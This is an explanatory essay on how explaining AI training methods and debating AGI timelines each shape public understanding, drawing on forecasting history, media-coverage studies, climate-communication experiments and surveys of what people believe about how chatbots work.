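# How Explaining AI Methods and Debating AI Timelines Affect Public Understanding of AI Progress

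## Two ways of telling the public about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. People outside the field hear about it mostly through explanations of methods and timeline claims. Explanations of methods describe how developers build, train and test AI systems. Timeline claims are predictions of when AI will reach some level, such as matching people at most intellectual work. The two often appear in the same article, and readers can easily take one as support for the other.

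The American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It gained a million users in five days, according to *The coverage of AI in the news media* (2025), Sanguinetti's review of research on AI journalism. Someone explaining the methods might say that OpenAI took a program already trained to predict text, trained it further on example conversations that people had written, and then adjusted it towards the kinds of reply that people ranked highest. Someone making a timeline claim might say that a machine that can talk about anything has arrived years early, and that at this pace machines will match us at most mental work within a decade.

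Both accounts could be true, but the first describes things that OpenAI did, so a reader can check it against the company's technical papers. The second needs a definition of "match us" and a reason to think the pace will hold, and the first account contains neither. Someone who hears that a chief executive expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 also learns nothing about how the system works or is trained. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work a skilled person can, though definitions differ and the predicted date depends on which one is used.

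### How developers make a language model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers gather web pages, books and computer code, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability.

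The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so training penalises the model far more when it gave the correct token a very low probability. Reducing the average error over trillions of tokens favours parameters that capture grammar, many facts, and regularities in arithmetic and code, because all of these help predict the next token.

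After pretraining alone, a language model continues text, which is different from answering questions. If someone enters "Which day last March was the wettest in Oslo?", the model may well produce four more quiz questions, because questions often come in lists.

Developers therefore next train the model on example conversations, written by people or by other models, in which a request gets a good reply. This training uses the same arithmetic as before on different text. The model now responds to the Oslo question with what looks like an answer, though it may be fluent and still name the wrong day.

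In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. For example, the reply stating that the model has no rainfall records for Oslo might get a high score. The model still produces one token at a time, but "it only predicts the next word" no longer describes everything training selected for.

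Finally, developers can turn the model into an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model's output contains a request, for instance to open a weather service's website. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. For the Oslo question, the agent might fetch a table of daily rainfall, run a few lines of code to find the largest figure, and report it. In most products the parameters stay fixed during this process, though developers also use reinforcement learning beforehand to train models on such many-step tasks.

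The methods used to train a model are easier to explain than the model itself. In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave readers several popular explainers, one of which said that "nobody fully understands" the mechanisms behind large models. Developers can usually say exactly how they adjusted a model's parameters, but much less about what the adjusted parameters compute or what a model ten times larger will do.

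### Sixty years of dates

The reasoning behind much of the talk about AI timelines dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. That prediction is separate from his argument, which describes what would happen after such a machine is built and gives no basis for estimating when that will be.

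Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future fail. He traced the term to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, basing the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He conceded that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if the forecast was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that would never "wake up". These details make the forecast much easier to check than the paper's tone suggests, although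 the end of its range is still four years away.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted machines of human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He also relied on exponential curves in computing. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in *Superintelligence* (2014) and turned to surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machines were likely by mid-century. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, returned to exponential growth in 2021 when he wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", borrowing the name of the rule of thumb about the doubling of components on a chip.

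By then the people giving the dates were also building the systems. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be "a few thousand days" away. (Three thousand days from then falls in late 2032.) In January 2025 he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that agents would soon join the workforce. That June, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030".

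Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* said it was possibly one to two years away, but possibly much further off. His earliest date had moved later, but it was still about as far away as before. Neither statement is a failed prediction, because both allowed for a much later arrival, but a reader who remembers only the year 2026 will think the first one failed.

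*Deep Hype* suggests that shifts in these timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. That may well be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because forecasts from experts more generally have moved the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a substantial shift over five years, from mid-century towards the near term. Forecasts still depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey covered in the same paper, the estimate for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still ninety years away.

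### Weizenbaum and the explainers

Explaining AI methods to the public also has a founding text, published at almost the same time as Good's. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. He opened by predicting that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He said he wanted this to happen to ELIZA.

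Weizenbaum then explained ELIZA's rules, which a patient reader could follow by hand to work out its replies. The program scans a sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for putting some of those parts back together. For example, one template looks for "you" followed later by "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts and puts the third, "hate", into a stock phrase to give "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA can also turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X means. When it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to an earlier topic.

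Weizenbaum also saw that much of the illusion came from ELIZA's users. If a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, and users assumed the same of the program. The background knowledge and insight they credited it with were, he wrote, "the speaker's contribution". A story he told later suggests that explaining the program might not dispel the illusion. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his 1976 account of his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months and then began conversing with it in earnest. After a few exchanges, he said, she asked him to leave the room.

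The story is famous, but it is weak evidence because it concerns one person and her employer told it to make a point. Knowing that ELIZA was "merely a computer program" also tells a person less than seeing the templates would. Still, the story casts some doubt on the 1966 remark, because it suggests that a person may know what a thing is and keep responding to it as if it were something else.

Several people and institutions have since tried to explain AI to the public. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened a free online course, *Elements of AI*, in 2018. The mathematics broadcaster Grant Sanderson has made widely watched animations of the arithmetic inside neural networks, the kind of function that language models use. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a video of about three and a half hours that explains pretraining,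 training on example answers and reinforcement learning to a general audience. These courses and videos explain the methods well. But nobody who watches Karpathy's video can then work out a chatbot's next reply with a pencil, so it lacks most or all of what made ELIZA stop seeming magical once it was explained.

### What the news carries

Researchers have counted many features of AI coverage, but they have seldom counted how much of it explains AI methods and how much debates AI timelines.

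The best figures on whether AI coverage focuses on the present or the future come from a quiet year for AI news. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety per cent were mainly about the present, and only five articles were solely about the future. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them. However, 41% of the articles contained at least one statement comparing the future with the present, and most of those statements were optimistic.

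This fits badly with the research as a whole. Sanguinetti reviewed 55 studies and describes a field that finds coverage speculative and shallow, keener to guess about the future than to examine the present. I suspect<br>

that much of the disagreement lies in the counting. An article about a hospital's scheduling software is "about the present" even if its last paragraph promises a revolution. The year matters too, since it ended five months before ChatGPT came out. Two studies in Sanguinetti's review found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after the launch as in the six months before, so the 90% figure may not hold for what people have read since.

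Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, searched 240 British articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) from March to December 2023. Words that present the technology as revolutionary, such as "transform" and "breakthrough", appeared in 63.8% of the articles. Wording that gives the systems human traits appeared in 14.6%, and words about a threat to human existence in 12.1%. None of this wording amounts to a claim about timelines, because it gives no dates.

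Much of what the press says about AI's future seems to be undated in this way. João Magalhães and Rik Smit followed three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, reports that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as uncertain. Such coverage would convince readers that AI will have a large impact without giving them any idea when.

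There is little evidence on how often news coverage explains AI methods. Sanguinetti notes a turn towards explanatory journalism after ChatGPT, based on a study of British coverage, but doesn't say what share of articles were explanatory. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and finds that only 9.2% centred on language models. A business framing also dominated the rest of the material. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the most common subjects in *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* coverage were effects on society and the economy. None of these studies reports how many articles explain training, so they don't show whether the public hears more about AI methods than about AI's future.

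The sources used in an article about AI are correlated with the kind of story it tells. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that in 2018, nearly 60% of British articles on AI were based on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Vicsek and her co-authors found that 71% of American articles quoting only people with a stake in the product stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those quoting no such people. The first group was also almost four times as likely to say that the future would be brighter. Reporters may pick sources to suit a story they already have in mind, so the quotes may not cause the difference.

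Studies of company statements have relied less on counting and more on close reading. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays about the future by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that neither discloses a technical finding. Two essays are too few to show how common this is in company statements. Both companies also publish long technical reports on their models, but fewer people read them.

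### What "understanding" can mean

Sanguinetti also notes that few studies connect the coverage to what the public thinks. Researchers who try to do so have to decide what to measure, because "public understanding of AI" covers at least four outcomes, and one can change without the others.

One kind of public understanding is knowing how AI works. A person with this understanding can say that a language model gets its abilities from training on text and from later scoring, and that it does not look up each reply among stored answers. Researchers can test this knowledge with questions that have right answers. They can also ask people to rate their own knowledge, which is easier but measures how much people think they know. Both are used as measures of AI literacy, which means knowledge of how AI works and how to judge its output.

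Another is judging present abilities, which means telling which tasks a current system does well and when to doubt a particular answer. People's behaviour is the test of this. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people relied on a model's responses, including self-contradictory ones, while searching for facts. A person could describe pretraining perfectly and still accept a false answer, or could learn from use where the errors tend to be without knowing anything about pretraining.

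Expectations of progress are harder to assess. Ideally, we would know whether they are calibrated, meaning that people's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated. The forecast Good called "more probable than not" failed, but a well-calibrated forecaster's 55% forecasts also fail 45% of the time. Hou and colleagues asked people whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. The answers show what people expect as of 2026. Researchers won't know how good those expectations are until between 2036 and 2046, unless they also ask about events that are due sooner.

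Attitudes, such as trust, worry and general warmth or coldness towards AI, are the easiest of the four to measure and the easiest to mistake for the others. A rise in worry does not mean that people know more about AI, or less. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, short videos that presented language models as machines or as tools changed people's trust and feelings but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities. If the story about Weizenbaum's secretary is right, she knew what the program was and still wanted to talk to it alone, which is the opposite of the reaction he had predicted for his readers.

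## Why explaining methods might, or might not, improve judgments about progress

Weizenbaum expected people to stop marvelling at ELIZA once they understood its rules, and some critics of today's chatbots hope for something similar. In a June 2025 essay, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, the *Atlantic* writer Tyler Austin Harper said that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that people who don't understand this come to believe that the machine thinks and feels. The blogger jsr6720 quoted the passage in *ai and the man behind the curtain*, acknowledged that this kind of description oversimplifies, and concluded that citizens will need AI literacy.

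Kelsey Piper also wants the public to understand the methods, but thinks Harper gets them wrong. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she complains that Harper keeps offering his essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. She thinks opponents of AI need an accurate account of it as much as enthusiasts do, because such an account would help them oppose AI more effectively.

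Harper and Piper make largely the same argument. Many people don't know how language models work, and a short explanation could teach them. Someone who understands the mechanism can check claims against it, and so is harder to mislead, whether by a company's announcement or a critic's dismissal. They can also work out which tasks suit the system. They will therefore judge AI's progress better. This last step is doubtful, because knowing how a system works today is different from knowing how fast its successors will improve.

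Knowing the methods does help a little with that step. Developers can score a computer program automatically by running it, but nobody has an automatic check for a good short story. Someone who understands reinforcement learning can therefore expect AI to improve faster at programming than at fiction. Piper's impressions fit this expectation, since Claude changed a video game's code for her with little help, but she thought AI still wrote less well than some journalists. This kind of forecast gives the rough order in which AI will get better at different tasks, but not the dates.

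### Why people ask for dates

People need dates to plan. Suppose a three-year course in translation takes another five years of work to pay for itself. A student deciding whether to enrol needs to know how likely machines are to take over most translation work within eight years. Hearing that they will "eventually" doesn't help her, and neither does a description of pretraining. A government planning its pension system has the same problem over a longer period.

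Good opened his 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Timing also matters in Amodei's January 2026 essay, but because of AI's dangers. He argues that powerful AI may be close enough that governments and companies should act on those dangers now. Both arguments would be much weaker if the machines were certain to be two centuries away.

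Piper wants people to hear about both methods and forecasts. She writes that there are reasons to expect AI to have little effect on the labour market and reasons to expect most white-collar work to disappear within five years, and she doesn't think a better explanation of how AI works settles which to expect. One reader thanked her for this, having seen other people treat the failure of the "stochastic parrot" view, that models merely mimic text, as proof that superintelligence would arrive within five to ten years.

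### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves out

The phrase accurately describes pretraining, but it is a mistake to treat what developers train a model to do as a limit on what the trained model can do.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For three tokens, P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b). So a model that gave every next token its correct probability would also give whole paragraphs, proofs and programs their correct probabilities. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to imperfect models. Its proof uses "distinguishers", which are tests on a run of tokens for telling a model's output from real text. If a distinguisher succeeds, its results can be used to adjust the model's probabilities and lower the training error. Once training has reduced the error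 as far as it can, no distinguisher of limited complexity can tell the model's output from real text.

Matching real text can be very hard. The same paper uses the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", which a model can't complete reliably unless it can factor the number. The person who wrote such a line may have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The model receives the product first, so its task is much harder. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people reduce to next-token prediction "with a sufficiently performant model".

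None of this guarantees that real training produces such a model. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even very simple predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, provided they train on examples with the intermediate steps written out. Someone has to supply those steps, and some functions need a great many.

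*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning task on which a model fails even after training on many examples of it. Standard training always gives the model the correct earlier tokens, so on a route-finding problem the model can learn to get each step from the previous one without ever learning to choose the first turn. The paper also discusses training methods that avoid this problem. Next-token training does have weaknesses, but researchers had to find them by experiment and proof and could not have worked them out from the slogan.

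The slogan fits even less well after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model produces a correct proof in one attempt out of ten thousand. That rate might be about right as an estimate of what people write, but training with an automatic proof checker will raise it, because the training rewards correct proofs however rare they are in ordinary text. The model still computes a probability for each token, but that probability no longer estimates how often a person would write the token. An agent can also use tools, for example by passing the factoring problem to ordinary software. In 2026, language models settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, such as Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and they could not have copied those answers from their training text.

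To show what pretraining alone produces, Piper installed a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that had no later training. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with an invented history of a president who resigned. The example is slightly unfair to pretraining, because GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and Piper admits that it is a weak predictor. A commenter objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts the predictions, and that almost all of the information comes from pretraining. The commenter is right about the form of the output and may be right about the source of the information, but neither point limits what the output can contain.

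Scott Alexander addresses this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction. People doing a sum are not thinking about reproduction, and similarly we can't infer what computation happens inside a model from its training objective. He describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This shows that a model can predict the next token by methods nobody would guess from that description, though the finding covers one narrow task and doesn't show that Claude thinks as people do.

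All this removes one reason to expect AI to stall, but it gives no reason to expect any particular speed. Speed depends on how many chips companies buy, how much useful data they find, which new training methods researchers invent, and how hard the remaining problems are. On the last point, a guest on the podcast of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that doctors would not do much better by thinking faster, because medical research has only discovered so much about how bodies and drugs work. This is a better argument for slow progress than the slogan, because people can check whether progress in each field is limited by a lack of ideas or by the need for experiments. The argument is weaker in mathematics, where most work needs no laboratory.

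### Dates without reasons

A date alone also gives people very little to judge. Someone who hears only that AGI will arrive in 2030 can believe it or not, but can't check it until then, and even then people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Suppose instead that a forecaster says developers will use ten times as much computing power within two years, and that each tenfold increase so far has halved the error rate on some test (both figures are invented). The listener can look up the past error rates now, and next year she can look up how much computing power developers are using. She can also ask whether the test resembles the work she cares about. Vinge's forecast was useful because he tied it to computer hardware, which people could check in the same way.

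When people have no reasons to examine, they tend to judge a claim by who is making it. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), describe this in arguments about global warming, where people who discuss the evidence without the mechanism often end up comparing authorities or questioning each other's motives. Relying on the speaker is particularly awkward with AI, because many of the best-informed people also have a product to sell.

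### What happened when researchers explained global warming

Ranney and Clark were challenging a widespread pessimism about whether giving people facts changes their minds. The "deficit model" holds that people doubt a scientific conclusion because they lack information, so supplying it will remove the doubt. The model has a weak record. *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which American conservatives who knew more science were more likely to doubt global warming. Kahan's explanation, according to the climate website Skeptical Science, is that people's political and cultural identity can be strong enough to stop evidence from changing their minds.

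Ranney and Clark replied that general science knowledge was the wrong thing to measure, because hardly anyone knew the mechanism of global warming itself. They asked 270 people, most of them visitors to parks in San Diego, to explain it. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, 3% named the greenhouse effect, and nobody correctly described how the gases absorb light. Even so, 80% accepted that the world was warming. People who knew more tended to accept it more, but the correlation was a modest 0.22.

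They then wrote a 400-word explanation of global warming. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, and the Earth gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared, which slows its escape. When people add more of these gases, energy leaves more slowly and the Earth gets warmer. In an experiment with 126 students, the share who could explain how light entering the atmosphere differs from light leaving it rose from 20% to 56% after they read the text. Acceptance of global warming rose too. Further experiments repeated the result online and found that most of the gain remained several days later. Conservatives gained about as much as liberals in a sample of 38 adults, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

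Most of these experiments compare people's answers before and after reading, with no group that read about something else. Ranney and Clark did include groups who skipped the first questionnaire, to check whether people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Two of their other experiments raise a bigger problem for the idea that explaining mechanisms has a special effect. In one, seven accurate statistics with no mechanism raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8 on a nine-point scale. In the other, a handful of misleading statistics lowered it. People seem to have changed their views to fit the facts they were shown, even when those facts were chosen to mislead them.

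Ranney later joined a German team that ran the comparison with control groups. In one experiment in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues, 2021), the team randomly assigned people to read the 400-word text, a simpler version built around an actual greenhouse, or a text about research on communication. In another, people watched a four-minute video on the mechanism, watched a video on the consequences of warming, or watched nothing. Rotman and colleagues also compared an explanation of the mechanism with a text on consequences and with no text.

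| Experiment | People | Knowledge of the mechanism | Acceptance of global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranney and Clark, students online | 80 | 3.8 before, 6.5 after (0–9) | 6.20 before, 6.54 after (1–9) |
| Ranney and Clark, adults online | 38 | 1.9 before, 4.8 after (0–9) | 6.3 before, 6.6 after (1–9) |
| Taube and colleagues, text | 178 | 4.57, against 2.17 in the control group (0–9) | 7.00, against 6.97 in the control group (1–9) |
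| Taube and colleagues, video | 219 | 6.09, against 2.37 in the control group (0–9) | rose by 0.20, against 0.03 in the control group |
| Rotman and colleagues, text | 140 | 7.80, against 6.80 in the control group (out of 10) | 5.91, against 6.00 in the control group (1–7) |

Knowledge rose in every study, but acceptance of global warming changed less consistently. It rose by a few tenths of a point in the before-and-after studies, and it did not differ between groups in the two experiments that compared a text with a control group. In the video experiment, the consequences video raised acceptance by 0.21, as much as the mechanism video did, while teaching people almost nothing about the mechanism. The differences between the three groups' gains were also too small to rule out chance. One possible reason for the small gains is that many participants already accepted global warming, so their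 acceptance could not rise much. Taube and colleagues also mention a successful replication by another laboratory (Joslyn and Demnitz, 2020), in which explaining the mechanism increased how much people would give to a climate cause, especially among conservatives.

Rotman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanation changes beliefs indirectly. People who read it reported a bigger change in their understanding, and people who reported a bigger change believed more firmly in global warming. But the second link is only a correlation, because the study randomized who read the explanation, not how much people felt their understanding had changed.

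Applying these results to AI also raises a more basic difficulty. Ranney and Clark think a mechanism can "break ties" between opposing camps, because anyone who denies the conclusion has to say where the mechanism fails. This works for global warming because the mechanism supports the disputed claim. If greenhouse gases slow the escape of energy, adding more of them warms the Earth. How much it warms depends on other quantities, which no one could work out from the 400-word explanation.

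People mostly argue about how much AI will progress and how soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2080 can agree on every detail of pretraining and reinforcement learning, so teaching them those details won't settle their disagreement. A closer climate analogy would be an experiment that explained the greenhouse effect and then asked people in which year warming would pass three degrees.

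### Feeling that one understands

An explanation may also leave people thinking they know more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

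The basic result has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. People may lower their ratings simply because they are asked twice, so two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included groups who explained nothing. The paper also found that trying to explain one thing can lower people's confidence about others. For example, people who tried to explain a zipper then reported knowing less about how snow forms.

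Part of the illusion may come from confusing the ability to use something with knowledge of how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices. Half saw each device whole and rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average. The other half saw each device opened up or in pieces, and their average rating was 4.22. Chatbot users see a box of text and none of the workings behind it, so people who use one every day could easily feel that they know how it works.

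Trying to explain how a zipper works lowers people's confidence that they understand it, whereas reading an explanation tends to raise confidence. In Ranney and Clark's online experiment with students, self-rated knowledge rose from 4.5 to 5.6 after participants read the 400-word explanation. Their scores on the knowledge questions also rose, so the added confidence was partly justified. Confidence gained from videos may be less justified. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that people who have just had something explained to them are particularly prone to overestimate how much they understand. By contrast, self-rated knowledge fell from 5.2 to 4.2 when participants had to guess each of Ranney and Clark's seven statistics before seeing the true figure.

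Some researchers hoped that people who discovered their own ignorance would become more moderate. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people who tried to explain in detail how a policy would work moved towards the centre, while people who listed reasons for their view did not. Ranney and Clark cited this study to support their view of mechanisms. The open-science group FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, and both failed. In one of them, by Crawford and Ruscio (2021), participants rated their understanding lower after explaining, but the key effects on their political views did not appear. Similarly, someone who finds that they can't explain how a chatbot works may admit it and still expect AGI in the same year as before.

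### What studies of AI should find

If AI is like these other subjects, explaining its methods should raise people's scores on questions with right answers, as all the climate explanations did. It should also raise their confidence. People are most likely to become overconfident when they only watch or read, and least likely to when they first have to guess or explain something.

Whether an explainer raises or lowers people's expectations of AI progress should depend on what it emphasizes. One that focuses on next-token prediction should make people expect less of AI, and one that focuses on reinforcement learning with automatic checks should make them expect more, even if everything in both is true. An experiment that uses a single explainer would therefore measure the effect of that explainer's emphasis as much as the effect of explanation in general.

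Hearing a predicted date without the reasons for it should pull people's own forecasts towards that date, and may increase worry, without teaching them how AI systems work. Hearing the reasons too should help people tell when a forecast is out of date. For example, if a forecast depends on growth in computing power and that growth stops, people who heard the reason should revise their expectations sooner than people who heard only the year.

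Harper and Piper both rely on the prediction that people who understand the methods will judge progress more accurately, which is the hardest prediction to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to an explanation of methods, a debate about timelines, or neither. They would then ask for the probability that certain events will happen within a year or so, such as a model passing a particular test, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. A common score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. No published study appears to have run this experiment.

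## Surveys of how people think AI works

Harper and Piper agree that many people don't know how language models work, and surveys support this. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Their report focused on attitudes to AI, but they also published the full data. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the knowledge questions in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

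Most respondents (86%) said that a chatbot is for writing and answering questions with text, rather than playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. When asked what happens after someone types a question, only 28% chose the answer marked as correct, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

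People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write, with 39% correctly answering that it read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. When asked what an AI "hallucination" is, 51% knew it means the system has made something up, while 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind. That question partly tests vocabulary, since someone who has often caught a chatbot inventing references may never have heard the word.

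Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. Users and non-users were about equally likely to know what a hallucination is, at 49% and 52%. That gap is within the margin of error, which was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for groups within it.

Guessing makes the figures harder to interpret. If everyone had picked one of the four answers at random, about 25% would have been right, so 28% is barely above chance. But people can't all have picked at random, because more than seven times as many chose the database as chose the human writer. The four shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people were unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for, 34% knew that it means "large language model" and 48% said they weren't sure. Some of the 45% who chose the database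 may have had no view about chatbots until a pollster asked, and then picked the answer that sounded most like a computer.

### Whether chatbots look things up

Marking "looks it up" as wrong was more defensible in 2022 than it is now, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, which means many of them see a chatbot look things up.

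Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built into a web browser. Participants most often thought of it as a search engine that summarises its results. The researchers call this "surprisingly close" to the truth, since Copilot runs a Bing search and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The setting encouraged this idea, because Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" and the interviewer had begun by using it to fetch the day's weather.

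Their misconceptions still mattered. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed, which is true of a database but often not of a language model. They also took the links in an answer as proof that it was accurate, usually without opening them. One person asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and trusted a link because it seemed to come from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what was on the page, it turned out to describe a training course with "thyme" in its name, about talking to people in distress.

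*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, explains on one card that "there is no lookup strategy in the model itself", that newer systems can search outside the model, and that what the model writes may not match what the search finds. The 2025 survey did not distinguish between the model and the search, so someone who chose the database might have meant the search or might have wrongly believed that the model contains a store of exact answers.

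Survey writers can fix this by saying which kind of chatbot they mean. The knowledge test in *PatchLens* (2026) asks why "a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" would confidently cite a court case that doesn't exist. People choose from four explanations: a wrong entry in a stored database, a false fact copied from the training data, a temporary glitch, or the correct answer, which is that the model predicted likely text the same way it does when it produces true statements. This question also tests more useful knowledge than the next-word slogan, because a person who gets it right knows why a false answer can look just like a true one.

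The Searchlight questions have other scoring problems. Developers train models partly on answers that people have written, so the 23% who chose typed-in answers were describing a real but smaller part of the process. "Guessing what words should come next" is a poor description of a model after reinforcement learning, so someone who knows a good deal about AI might hesitate to choose it. The survey is good evidence that few Americans would describe a language model as a developer would, but weaker evidence that 72% of them believe something false.

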